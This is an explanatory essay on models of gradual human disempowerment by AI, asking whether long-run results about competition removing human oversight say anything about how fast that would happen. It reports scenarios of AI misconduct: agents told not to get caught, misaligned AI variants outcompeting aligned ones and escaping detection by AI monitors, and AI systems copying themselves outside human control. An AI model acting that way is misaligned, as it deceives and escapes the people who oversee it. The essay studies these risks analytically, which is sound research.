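# Long-run results and transition speed in models of human disempowerment

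## What do models of human disempowerment say about the long run?

Human disempowerment happens when people in general lose effective influence over the economy, the state and culture, whether or not anyone intends it. On a small scale, this could happen in a town where the council still meets but the one company that owns the port, the shops and the newspaper makes every important decision. Several artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have argued, some in words and some in mathematics, that competition between firms, between states or between AI systems themselves will eventually disempower humanity as a whole. Most of these arguments are about the long-run outcome, and very few include a date.

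*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases in which people have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence on machines and temporary loss of control do not qualify. People can also lose influence while keeping formal authority. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an end state in which people can still vote, but power has moved to automated processes that run the same with or without them.

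Human oversight means that people review, approve or can reverse the decisions machines make, as when a loan officer reads a program's recommendation and may refuse it. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the overseers of a high-risk system to understand its limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it, and be able to override its output. Oversight is different from influence, since a country could automate every loan decision and still vote on its banking law, but many of the arguments below move from the loss of one to the loss of the other.

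A cup of hot coffee illustrates the remaining terms, which come from the mathematics of change. An equilibrium is a state that a model does not leave by itself, such as coffee at room temperature. A long-run result states where a model ends up as time goes to infinity, such as "this coffee will end at room temperature". The transient is the model's behaviour between its starting point and its equilibrium, which for the coffee is the cooling. The convergence time is how long the model takes to come within a stated distance of its equilibrium, such as within one degree of room temperature. Coffee in a vacuum flask has the same equilibrium as coffee in an open cup but a far longer convergence time, so the long-run result alone does not show how long the coffee will stay hot.

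### The argument from competition

The argument that competition eventually removes all human oversight goes as follows. Suppose many firms use AI systems for similar work, and some of them pay people to check the output. Checking adds wages and delays decisions, so a firm that stops checking can charge less or answer sooner. It can also spend the savings on expansion, so it grows faster than its rivals, which can either copy it or keep checking and shrink. Either way, the share of work under human review falls. Firms that don't check have the same advantage however small that share becomes, so it keeps falling and can settle only at zero.

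In the long run, a firm that cuts its costs by 0.1% wins as surely as one that halves them. The size of the saving affects only the speed, for which population genetics has a standard formula. The long-run result therefore holds for any saving, however small, but the argument doesn't show how long the transition takes.

The chain above depends on oversight costing more than it brings in, for every kind of work, and continuing to do so. But checks catch errors that can lose a firm customers and lawsuits. Where courts or insurers make firms pay for their machines' mistakes, careful firms may be the ones that grow. Laws can also require a minimum level of human involvement. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, includes a defence-surveillance case in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, whatever the technology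 could do alone. Almost all of the interviewees described human approval as today's default, and many anticipated a looser, supervisory role. One of them, speaking of the energy industry, expected to build up confidence and then "incrementally release the human". That interviewee expected human control to loosen because of growing trust, rather than competition as in the chain above, and gave no schedule.

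*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) adds a mechanism that does not require competition between firms. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most mental work. People learn to check work by first doing it, so a firm that automates its junior jobs uses up expertise without replacing it. The supply of competent checkers then shrinks while the amount of work to check grows. The paper predicts an economy with enormous measured output and little human control if nobody builds shared means of verification and nobody makes firms pay for the risks they pass on to others.

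### Economy, culture and state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the best-known statement of the wider case, extends the competition argument from single firms to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people's labour and thought, which creates a lasting incentive to keep people fed, educated and reasonably willing to cooperate. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. AI that replaces human labour and thought would remove that incentive and also weaken deliberate steering.

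People currently supply most of the demand and work in the economy: consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and labour has received around 60% of it for over a century. As in the chain above, a firm that insists on strict oversight falls behind its competitors, perhaps until it can no longer compete. Other pressures also favour replacing people with AI. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. Human labour is subject to taxes and safety rules that don't apply to AI. People who expect machines to take over a skill stop learning it, which speeds up their replacement. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrinks. In the worse one, they cannot afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

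In culture, ideas, practices and works compete. Until now they have all needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, spread and select cultural material, this limit on harmful ideas weakens. The pressure to use AI is gentler than in the economy because it doesn't depend on the threat of bankruptcy. People may prefer an AI companion with unlimited patience or a song made to their taste, and abstaining gets harder as more of social life takes place through AI systems.

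Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials who may refuse an order. States compete for military and economic strength, and one that keeps people in these roles may lose ground to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which get their income from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and are therefore less accountable to them.

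Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to check another only moves the burden. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would lose the leverage they had as taxpayers and would depend on a state that is itself under pressure to do without them. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their profits on lobbying. This is a good argument that the pressures reinforce one another, but it doesn't rule out a set of checks that would hold, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves believe that people can still intervene. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as "stopgaps". How useful a stopgap is depends on how long it has to last, and estimating that would require knowing how fast disempowerment proceeds.

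*Gradual Disempowerment* does not give a rate for the transition. It says that decision-makers will "soon" face pressure to reduce human involvement and that those who resist will "eventually" lose their place to those who do not, but it does not say how long this will take. One diagram shows the share of tasks not yet automated dropping to zero in a fixed time, with wages rising and then collapsing before automation is complete, but it does not tie that time to calendar years. The paper quotes related work with widely different timescales and does not choose between them. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Critch put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control and dies out as a result at 50%, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a slow erosion of human values might take a relatively long time.

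### The argument from natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, reaches a similar conclusion from more general premises. The biologist Richard Lewontin gave three conditions under which natural selection occurs in any population, living or not: individuals differ, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three because developers and users will adapt many different agents to different jobs, build new agents out of old ones, and copy the agents that perform best.

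Hendrycks adds the premise that selection produces selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Suppose one business agent is instructed never to break the law and another is instructed not to get caught. They usually act alike, but the second occasionally has a profitable option that the first lacks, so over time it earns more and its owner's competitors adopt agents like it. Human overseers check the agents carefully at first, but "as months or years go by without the need for correction", firms drop the checks to save money.

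Hendrycks says more about timing than most. He argues that changes that take thousands of years in nature could take a single year among AIs, because speed depends on the number of generations, and a human lifetime could hold millions or billions of AI generations. But speed also depends on how much better the favoured variant does in each generation, and he gives no figure for that. His conclusion refers to "the long run" and treats the intensity of evolutionary pressure as the question still open, though a forecast would require it. It is also unclear what should count as a generation. A program might revise itself a thousand times an hour, but if customers choose between suppliers once a year, competition between suppliers has one round a year.

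In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich argue that selection need not produce selfishness. Lewontin's three conditions are so minimal that they hold both for wolves in a forest and for spaniels in a kennel, where the animals become meek and obedient because the breeder removes the aggressive ones. So far AI development looks more like the kennel, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. This limited point seems right, and it means the three conditions show only that some traits will spread, not which ones. But a breeder can also select for viciousness, as armies might, and Boudry and Friederich accept that Hendrycks's fear would be justified if AI systems "go feral" and copy themselves outside human control.

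Much then depends on who does the selecting, and for how long. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, who argue that AI capable of Darwinian evolution "may soon emerge", similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where they do not, but they are less reassured by the breeder scenarios. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, animal breeders selected for traits that left their control intact, whereas AI developers select for cognitive capacity, which may weaken their control.

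According to Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution of such systems would be a grave threat but thinks they overstate how close it is. They answer with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. That principle gives a reason to act without knowing when the threat will arrive, but it does not help establish the date. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for something more usable, a measurable threshold at which regulators could tell that a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls.

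### A formal result: the instability of mutualism

The arguments so far are verbal, and a mathematical version might settle the question of timing. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether people and AI will keep needing each other, so that the relationship stays good for both. Biologists call such a relationship mutualism.

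In the model, people get a share x of one unit of resources and the AI gets the rest. The human payoff is 1 − e^(−rx), where r is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people held everything and r was 1, which gives a baseline payoff of about 0.63. AI raises r, and if r becomes 3, people need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before.

The AI's capability, κ, is the rate at which it turns resources into progress on its own goal. It reaches this rate only if people receive at least the minimum share of resources needed to sustain the labour and institutions it relies on. Below that minimum, its output drops to a fraction θ of the full level. θ therefore measures the AI's independence, from 0 (it can do nothing without people) to 1 (it does not need them). Alignment, α, is the weight that human welfare carries in the AI's payoff.

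People and the AI divide the resources by bargaining, which guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed. Without a deal, the AI may still outbid people for land and energy, so both sides can accept a peaceful deal that leaves people worse off than if the AI had never existed.

Mohseni proves that when α is 0, a division that leaves both sides better off than they would be without each other exists only if people need a share smaller than 1 − θ, where θ is the AI's independence. The share they need is the larger of the share that restores their old welfare and the share that keeps them productive. The limit is 1 − θ because human cooperation is worth that fraction of the AI's output, so the AI will give up at most that much. If people need a third, no such division exists once independence reaches two thirds. The condition does not depend on the AI's capability, κ. Even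 when such a division exists, an AI with strong bargaining power may push people below their baseline.

Once θ is 1, only alignment can keep people at their baseline. If the AI has all the bargaining power, the required alignment is κ/(κ + u′), where u′ is the marginal value of resources to people at the share that restores their baseline. With r = 3, this is 0.48 when κ is 1, 0.90 when κ is 10 and 0.999 when κ is 1,000. The individual figures depend on the units of measurement, so Mohseni relies only on the trend towards 1 as κ rises.

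In a model of competition among AI variants, aligned variants leave people a share a of their resources. Misaligned variants leave people nothing, but monitors detect them with probability q and then take away a fraction σ of their resources. If variants grow in proportion to what they keep, misaligned ones spread whenever σq is less than a. If the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, detection weakens as misalignment spreads, which creates a tipping point. With a = 0.2, σ = 0.5 and a detection probability of 0.8 when all monitors are aligned, misaligned variants take over if they start as more than half the population and die out if they start as less.

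The paper uses "unstable" in two senses, neither of which implies rapid change. Mutualism based on exchange is unstable in that it does not last as capability rises. A population of aligned AIs is unstable in that misaligned AIs can invade it unless someone reliably punishes them.

These results depend heavily on their assumptions. Mohseni assumes that as the AI becomes more capable, it becomes more independent and a stronger bargainer, failed talks become worse for people, and the harm people can do to the AI shrinks relative to its output. Mohseni gives reasons for these assumptions but does not derive them, and acknowledges that the AI's dependence on people might not end if new tasks for them keep appearing. The trend of required alignment towards 1 also requires that no amount of resources can satisfy the AI's goals and that the value it gains from resources outgrows what people gain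 from theirs. The benchmark is welfare, so the basic model would count it as mutualism if people stayed above their old standard of living as dependants with no say in anything, although most people would call that disempowerment.

The result includes a rate of change but no date. The misaligned share z changes at the speed z(1 − z)(a − σq) per unit of model time, and Mohseni doesn't specify whether that unit is an hour or a decade. Mohseni also traces an illustrative path on which an index runs from 0 to 1 as the AI becomes capable and independent. Mutualism by exchange ends at 0.27 on this index, which is less than three years from the start if the whole path takes ten years, or 27 years if it takes a century. Mutualism of any kind ends at 0.75 without selection among variants and somewhere between 0.68 and 0.29 with it, depending on a selection speed that Mohseni sets by hand.

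Under another of the theorems, the human share falls to the baseline share or below "in finite time" if even one AI with resources is insufficiently aligned. The proof guarantees only that the resources of the poorly aligned AIs grow relative to those of the others at least as fast as a small power of time. With a baseline share of one third, this guarantee would allow a hundredfold rise in that ratio to take more than a million periods. The actual fall may be far quicker, but the theorem does not establish this.

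### What "eventually" runs together

A claim such as "competition will eventually remove human oversight" combines answers to three questions, with a different kind of evidence for each.

The direction of the pressure depends on whether dropping a check is profitable, which researchers can already study job by job. There are strong reasons to expect it to be profitable in many markets, but they are weaker where liability is strict. Boudry and Friederich show that selection alone does not determine the direction.

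In the simple chain of reasoning, the process ends at zero, but a legal floor would stop it earlier. Mohseni's selection model has two possible end states, and the starting point determines which one it reaches. Knowing that the pressure is downward is not enough to determine which of these outcomes applies.

The speed of a transition can matter more than its end point. A process that leaves 5% of important decisions under human review within three years may do more damage than one that heads for zero over three centuries, and in either case people may lose the means of recovery well before the end point. Formal models can address time. Bauer's model of how courts treat penalties for lost oversight yields exact recovery times and the amount of random disturbance at which an apparently irreversible change becomes reversible. Mohseni advises that, while people can still halt the transition,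 they build devices that commit AI systems to future terms. This presupposes that there is time to build them, but Mohseni's model does not measure how much.

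## What does a proof about the limit establish, and what does it leave out?

Long-run results about human disempowerment are attractive because they do not require predicting the path to the outcome, just as the temperature of the room is enough to predict the final temperature of a cup of coffee. Nobody can foresee the order in which firms will automate their departments or which governments will object, but if dropping a human check saves money year after year, there will be pressure to drop it in all of these futures.

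### The case for reasoning from equilibria

Weak, persistent pressures are easy to miss in data. Suppose the share of decisions that people review drifts down by 1% a year, while scandals, fashions and new laws push it up or down by 5%. A few years of records would show mostly noise. Someone who compared what people lose by checking with what they lose by not checking could detect the drift much sooner.

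Equilibrium reasoning also distinguishes arrangements that sustain themselves from those that need continual support. If courts make firms pay for their machines' errors, and reviewers cost less than the damages, firms will employ reviewers because it saves them money. If review loses money and only a rule keeps it in place, the rule has to survive every election and lobbying campaign for as long as there is pressure to repeal it. A rule with a 1% chance of repeal each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. So a proof that the unregulated limit is zero implies that the rule's supporters will have to keep defending it indefinitely, but it does not show that the rule will fail soon.

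Several researchers have built a series of workshops around this way of thinking. According to Schaeffer (2025), in *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*, the July 2025 meeting was organised by David Duvenaud, Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, all co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*. In their announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they hoped to learn "which positive equilibria are stable, if any" and asked whether future civilisations have several basins of attraction (a basin is the set of starting points that lead to the same equilibrium). The third workshop was held in May 2026. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, includes similar questions about which good stable states people might hope to reach and whether any equilibria preserve human values that don't help anyone compete.

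Two talks at the 2025 meeting show what such reasoning can establish. Morgan MacInnes, presenting work with Allan Dafoe, argued that a society's institutions affect both its people's welfare and its competitive performance, so competition selects among institutions and can favour those that make people worse off. Liam Patell replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread in a population. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, Patell argued that equilibria that preserve welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. The disagreement is useful because it suggests that the number of competitors may matter. Neither argument depends on a date. Duvenaud said afterwards that he wished the organisers had pressed speakers for more precise hypotheses about the future, even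 implausible ones.

The keynote, Joe Carlsmith's "Can Goodness Compete?", distinguishes coordination problems from a harder problem, in which good values are themselves a handicap. An arms race is a coordination problem. Both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so they have a reason to coordinate if they can make their promises credible. To examine the harder problem, Carlsmith considers what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever works for agents with bad ones and so have no inherent disadvantage. Schaeffer's notes record many reasons why this might not hold. For instance, an agent that refuses to lie cannot copy a strategy of lying. And an agent that wants only to grow and consume has no reason to sign a treaty against growth, so ordinary coordination doesn't help. The classic answer is to prevent or constrain the competition, which would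 again mean indefinitely maintaining something that wouldn't last on its own. Carlsmith's subject is the very long term, and he doesn't settle what happens in the next hundred years.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is the rise of agriculture, which took thousands of years. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to outnumber and defeat hunter-gatherers, who had to migrate, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced, and nobody had chosen this path for humanity.

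Assadi lists three conditions that could prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Failing that, separate states could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Failing both, defence could become so much easier than attack that local authorities could ignore their competitors. If an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent, its probability is at least the product of the probabilities that each is absent, given that the earlier ones are. Someone who gives each condition an even chance must therefore accept at least 12.5%, and someone who gives each 80% must accept at least 0.8%. Assadi does not defend a particular figure. He shows how confident a person must be in at least one of these conditions to dismiss the possibility, provided that nothing else could stop the competition.

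Assadi also considers the objection that many apparently uncompetitive practices persist. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, though it is generally safer, and some constitutions and religions have kept disadvantageous features for centuries. He replies that people can sustain such choices today because they live far above subsistence, which may not last, and because technology has been changing too quickly for competition to take full effect at any one stage. In both replies, he defends the long-run claim by conceding a good deal about the next century or two.

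Duvenaud is also cautious about the limit. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that AI will strengthen the competitive forces that lead to outcomes nobody wants, but will also help people see what is happening and coordinate, and that it isn't clear which effect will dominate in the long run. He thinks the most likely path is that people gradually lose their connection to the state, perhaps until much of the military runs without them, and then something quicker happens, such as a coup. Even an entirely correct equilibrium model of the gradual part might be of little use for predicting how such a transition ends.

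### Four horizons

Even game theorists use "in the long run" in more than one sense, and a small example helps to separate them. Firms in a market trade with one another, and each follows one of two conventions. Under "signing", a person at each firm approves every order. Under "automatic", programs settle orders between themselves. Two signing firms earn 5 each from a trade, because their clerks catch costly errors. Two automatic firms earn 4 each. When a signing firm trades with an automatic firm, the automatic firm earns 3 and the signing firm earns nothing, because its clerks can't keep up.

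If a share p of all firms is automatic, a signing firm earns 5(1 − p) on average and an automatic firm earns 3(1 − p) + 4p. Automatic firms earn more when p is above one third, which is the tipping point between the two conventions. Both conventions are equilibria, since a firm does best to sign when nearly everyone signs and to go automatic when nearly everyone is automatic.

Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish four horizons, which apply to this market as follows.

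- **Short run.** The market has had little chance to move. If 20% of firms were automatic at the start, about 20% still are.
- **Medium run.** Firms begin to respond to what pays, and the automatic share starts to fall.
- **Long run.** The market reaches an equilibrium, and the starting point decides which one. From 20% it ends with everyone signing, and from 40% it ends with everyone automatic.
- **Ultralong run.** Firms occasionally make mistakes or experiment. Very rarely, enough of them do so together to carry the market over the tipping point and into the other convention. Over a long enough time this happens again and again in both directions, and the starting point no longer matters.

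We can ignore history only in the ultralong run, so a claim such as "competition will remove oversight wherever we start" is about the ultralong run. Papers use these labels differently. Binmore and Samuelson point out that what they call an ultralong-run equilibrium is named a "long-run equilibrium" in an influential earlier paper by Kandori, Mailath and Rob. Mohseni's model of competing AI variants yields a long-run result in Binmore and Samuelson's sense, because misaligned variants take over only if they start as more than half of the population. If they start below that tipping point, they stay below it unless something pushes them past it.

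### How long the ultralong run can be

Suppose that in each round every firm picks the convention that would have paid best in the previous round, except that with a probability of 5% it picks the other one by mistake. If there are ten firms and all are signing, the market leaves the signing convention when at least four err in the same round, since three would be less than a third. It leaves the automatic convention when at least seven err in the same round. Four or more firms err together about once in 1,000 rounds, and seven or more about once in 12 million, so in the long run the market spends more than 99.99% of its rounds in the automatic convention.

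As mistakes become rarer, that percentage approaches 100. Game theorists call the automatic convention stochastically stable, meaning that the process spends nearly all of its time there when the probability of a mistake is close to zero. In this example, everyone earns less under the automatic convention than under the other one. It is stochastically stable because it is risk-dominant, meaning that it has the higher expected payoff for a firm that thinks its partners are equally likely to follow either convention (3.5 against 2.5 here).

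This result is rigorous and holds for any number of firms, but it does not establish how long the change takes. The table below gives the average time for a market that starts with everyone signing to first cross the tipping point, if one round takes a day.

| Firms in the market | Mistakes needed in one round | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 2.7 years |
| 20 | 7 | 81 years |
| 50 | 17 | 18 million years |
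| 100 | 34 | 20 quadrillion years |

The same theorem applies to every row. For ten firms it is a reasonable forecast, but for a hundred it concerns a timescale more than a million times the age of the universe. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, describe a common criticism of the whole approach, which is that when the noise is small enough, the time needed to escape from the "wrong" equilibrium grows exponentially with population size.

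### The order of limits

The table also shows why the order in which limits are taken can change the answer. If the number of firms is fixed and time goes to infinity, the market spends almost all of its time on automatic. If time is fixed instead, even at a million years, and the number of firms goes to infinity, the chance that the market leaves the signing convention within that time falls to zero. A proof that oversight disappears "in the limit" therefore doesn't by itself establish whether it disappears in a large economy within any given time.

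Binmore and Samuelson argue that much of the work of building an evolutionary model lies in choosing the order in which to take its limits. In their model, they first let time go to infinity, then shrink the length of a round towards zero, then let the population grow without bound, and finally let the mutation rate (the chance that someone who means to copy a practice adopts the other one) go to zero. Time has to come first because the ultralong run depends on random shocks, which average out in a very large population. If the rounds shrink and the population grows before time goes to infinity, the result is the replicator dynamics, a set of equations without randomness in which a practice spreads in proportion to its advantage over the average. Those equations approximate the long run well, but they cannot describe the ultralong run because the population never jumps from one basin to another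 under them.

The order of the last two limits sometimes makes no difference, and in a market with two conventions like the one above, it doesn't change which convention wins. Where the order does matter, Binmore and Samuelson let the population grow first. If mutation vanished first, a practice that died out by accident could never come back, and the model would be stuck in an absorbing state, which a process cannot leave once it has entered. Oversight might be lost this way if the last people who know how to review a certain kind of decision retire. Whether the model should allow that practice to return depends on facts about the world, but the mathematician decides it, perhaps without noticing, by choosing the order of the limits.

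Binmore and Samuelson also found that the selected equilibrium can depend on the source of the noise. Their agents, called "muddlers", each compare their recent earnings, which are partly luck, with a fixed target. An agent that falls short gives up its practice and copies an agent chosen at random. Under these rules the model sometimes selects the convention that pays everyone best, even when the other one is risk-dominant, so a market of muddlers could conceivably end up signing. This weakens one part of the case for equilibrium reasoning, the claim that long-run results need fewer details than forecasts. That claim holds when there is only one equilibrium, but when there are several, the end point can depend on details such as how firms learn.

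### When convergence is fast

The extremely long waits in the table depend on three assumptions in the example: every firm trades with every other, mistakes are equally likely however much the firm loses by them, and the change has to happen all at once. Game theorists have relaxed each of these assumptions and found far shorter waits.

Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, compared populations in which anyone may meet anyone with populations in which people deal only with a few neighbours. In a large, fully mixed population, the outcome depends largely on history. When people have few neighbours, evolutionary forces can determine the outcome within a reasonable time. To see why, suppose the firms are on a ring and each trades only with the firm on either side. If two adjacent firms go automatic by mistake in the same round, each now has one automatic partner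 out of two. That is above the tipping point of one third, so both stay automatic. Their outer neighbours also have one automatic partner out of two, so they follow in the next round, and the change spreads around the ring. Any given adjacent pair makes this double mistake about once in 400 rounds. A ring of 10,000 firms has a hundred times as many pairs as a ring of 100, so a hundred times as many of these patches form, and the conversion takes a few dozen rounds in either case.

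Montanari and Saberi found in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games* that innovations of this type spread slowly on well-connected networks, such as random ones, and quickly on poorly connected ones that resemble a line or a grid. Epidemics, by contrast, spread fastest where everyone is in contact, because one contact is enough to catch a disease. A firm changes its convention only when enough of its partners have changed, and a small closed group reaches that point more easily. Human review might therefore disappear quickly within a tight cluster, such as a group of trading desks that deal mainly with each other, but survive for a long time in a practice that depends on the whole market.

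Ellison's *Basins of Attraction* (2000) showed that evolution is faster when it can move in small steps between intermediate steady states. He measures how firmly a convention holds by its radius, roughly the number of mistakes needed to leave its basin. The coradius is the largest number needed to reach that basin from anywhere else, and the modified coradius reduces this number to account for intermediate steady states along the way. If the radius is larger than the modified coradius, the convention is stochastically stable, and the modified coradius bounds how long it takes to reach the convention.

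A change can happen much sooner if the market can rest partway through. As a rough calculation, if ten firms must err in the same round, and each errs with a probability of 5%, the wait is about ten trillion rounds. If the same change can happen in five stages of two mistakes each, and the market can rest after each stage, the wait is about 400 rounds per stage, or 2,000 in total. Firms seem likely to give up oversight in stages. A firm can stop reviewing small orders while still reviewing large ones, then raise the threshold a year later. The energy-industry interviewee who expected to release the human incrementally was describing a change of this kind.

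Kreindler and Young went back to the fully mixed market, the slow case, and asked whether the noise has to be close to zero. In their model, firms are more likely to make a mistake when they lose less by it. A firm surrounded by signers loses a lot by going automatic and seldom does so. Once a tenth of its partners are automatic, it loses less and makes that mistake more often, which raises the automatic share further. Kreindler and Young proved that the waiting time grows exponentially with the number of firms if the noise is below a critical level, but has a ceiling that doesn't depend on the number of firms if the noise is above it.

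The critical error rate is low. If firms go automatic by mistake more than about 12% of the time when everyone else is signing, selection is fast however slight the new convention's advantage. The critical rate for the payoffs in the example above is about 4.3% by Kreindler and Young's formula. At an error rate of 4%, the automatic share climbs to about 9% and stalls, and a large market then needs a rare chance event to move further. At 5%, the share never quite stalls, and 90% of firms are automatic after each has reconsidered its convention about 15 times. Their general estimate for an error rate near 5% is 20 to 50 periods, similar to the waits on local networks. Each actor reconsiders once per period on average, so the transition takes decades if firms rethink their review procedures every year, and two to four years if they do so every month.

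Kreindler and Young add that "noise" need not mean error, since firms that never make mistakes but differ in how much they gain from each convention produce the same dynamics. Real firms differ a great deal, so the fast results are probably a better guide to real markets than the quadrillions of years in the table. But disempowerment could still be slow. Within a small range of noise levels, the same limit result is compatible with a transition that takes a few years and with one that never happens in practice, so it isn't evidence for either.

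### Speed as a prediction

The economist Anthony Atkinson raised a similar issue about growth theory in 1969. He observed that economists often proved that every path in a model leads to an equilibrium without asking how long it takes to get there. He argued that the speed of change is also a prediction of the model, so researchers who ignore it lose a way to test the model and information about how it relates to the world.

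*Transitional Dynamics and Economic Growth in the Neoclassical Model* (King and Rebelo, 1989) summarises one of Atkinson's own calculations that is especially relevant to disempowerment. Atkinson studied a model in which capital owners' share of income falls to zero in the long run. He showed that the share could stay almost constant for a century on its way to zero, so the model was not refuted by records of actual economies, in which the share had barely moved over a hundred years. For example, if capital earns half as much as labour and that ratio falls by 0.2% a year, capital's share of income heads for zero, but after a hundred years it has only fallen from 33% to 29%. The same would be true of a human share of income or of decisions. A century of stability would not disprove a model in which that share ends at zero, and the model would give people alive today no reason to expect a noticeable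 change.

The neoclassical growth model, which is at the centre of this debate, describes an economy that saves part of its output and invests it in machines. Each extra machine adds less output than the one before, so the stock of capital, adjusted for growth in the workforce and in technology, settles at a steady state. In 1963, Ryuzo Sato used parameters from US data to calculate how long the economy would take to adjust after a change in the savings rate. King and Rebelo quote his results: 4 years for 10% of the adjustment, 30 years for half, 50 years for 70% and 100 years for 90%.

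These figures fit a gap that closes by about 2.3% a year. Near the steady state, the gap closes at a yearly rate of roughly labour's share of income times the sum of the growth rates of the workforce and technology. With a labour share of two thirds and growth rates of 1.5% and 2%, this gives 2.3%. But the calculation treats the savings rate as the share of income left for new machines after worn-out ones have been replaced. If savings also have to cover replacements, and machines wear out at 10% a year, that 10% is added to the growth rates. The gap then closes at 9% a year, and half of the adjustment takes under eight years instead of thirty. Kazuo Sato pointed out in 1966 that including replacements in this way makes the transition much faster. Both versions converge to a steady state, so a theorist who checks only for convergence could miss the difference in speed.

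King and Rebelo challenged long transitions more fundamentally. They replaced the fixed savings rate with households that plan ahead, and used the model to try to explain a sevenfold rise in output over a century, about what the United States had experienced. When capital is scarce, an extra machine is very productive and savings earn a high return, so households save heavily and the economy catches up quickly. The transition was very rapid unless households were far less willing to shift their spending over time than economists generally assume.

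King and Rebelo also found that a long transition would have side effects that people should have noticed. If capital receives a third of income, an economy whose output is one seventh of its final level only because it lacks capital must have 1/343 of its final capital stock, and the return on an extra unit of capital must be 49 times its final level. Even if the transition had to explain only half of the century's growth, the model implied a return of about 40% a year at the beginning. It could explain Japan's growth after the Second World War only with an interest rate of nearly 500% in 1950. King and Rebelo tried making investment costly to adjust, separating the production of machines from that of consumer goods, and letting the country borrow abroad. Each change could remove the absurd interest rates, but it introduced another false implication, such as wild swings in the price of existing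 capital relative to new capital.

They concluded that the approach to the steady state explains very little of observed growth, and that economists should look at what moves the steady state itself. This supports equilibrium reasoning, since a model's equilibrium is worth knowing if the model converges quickly. But it has not settled the matter for growth models in general. In *When is the long run?*, Gallo (2022) took up Atkinson's question for two models in which demand drives growth. Gallo started from a steady state, raised the growth rate of the part of demand set outside the models from 2.5% to 3.5% a year, and simulated the resulting path, with parameters mostly based on US data. The adjustment generally took longer than any economically meaningful span, and Gallo advises researchers and policymakers to pay more attention to the path than to the steady state.

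Both sides in this debate calculate a speed, then look for other things that would have to be true if that speed were right. Most work on disempowerment does not yet do this. Someone who expects oversight to decline slowly because firms trust human reviewers more could check whether customers pay extra for reviewed work. Someone who expects a quick decline because review is expensive should be able to find firms that have already gained market share by dropping it.

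### When a limit is informative

We can use a limit to predict where a process will actually be only if the parameters that determine the limit stay roughly constant for longer than the process takes to converge. For example, coffee ends at room temperature only if the room's temperature stays the same. If someone resets the thermostat every five minutes, the room's temperature keeps changing before the coffee can reach it, so the room's temperature at any moment is a poor guide to the coffee's.

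If the gap between Ryuzo Sato's economy and its steady state closes by 2.3% a year, and the steady state shifts every ten years, the economy covers only about a fifth of the distance before the next shift. At 9% a year it would cover about three fifths. The parameters in models of disempowerment include the price of AI, its error rate, the liability courts attach to those errors and the number of competing firms. Several of these have been changing from year to year, and a shock or a new law may move them further before any equilibrium is near.

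Assadi describes the same condition in biological terms. In a selective sweep, an advantageous variant spreads until it has replaced all the others. Assadi argues that rapid technological change has prevented such sweeps among modern institutions, because a variant that is advantageous at one level of technology loses its advantage at the next before it has spread everywhere. Competition between firms that use AI could be interrupted in the same way, unless AI speeds up the sweeps as much as it speeds up technological change.

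A weaker condition is enough to establish only the direction of change. The saving from dropping a human check can vary from year to year, and as long as it never becomes a loss, the pressure never favors more review. But this pressure may not eliminate review entirely. If the saving halves every decade, for example because cheap tools make human review cost almost nothing, the total pressure over all time is finite, and the share of work under review can settle well above zero.

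The condition for a limit result may also hold later even if it fails now. Assadi thinks that technological progress might eventually stagnate, in which case one set of practices could remain advantageous indefinitely, leaving enough time for competition to produce the long-run result. The result could then be a good guide to the thousand years after the change stops, even if it is a poor guide to the next thirty.

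## How is the speed of selection calculated?

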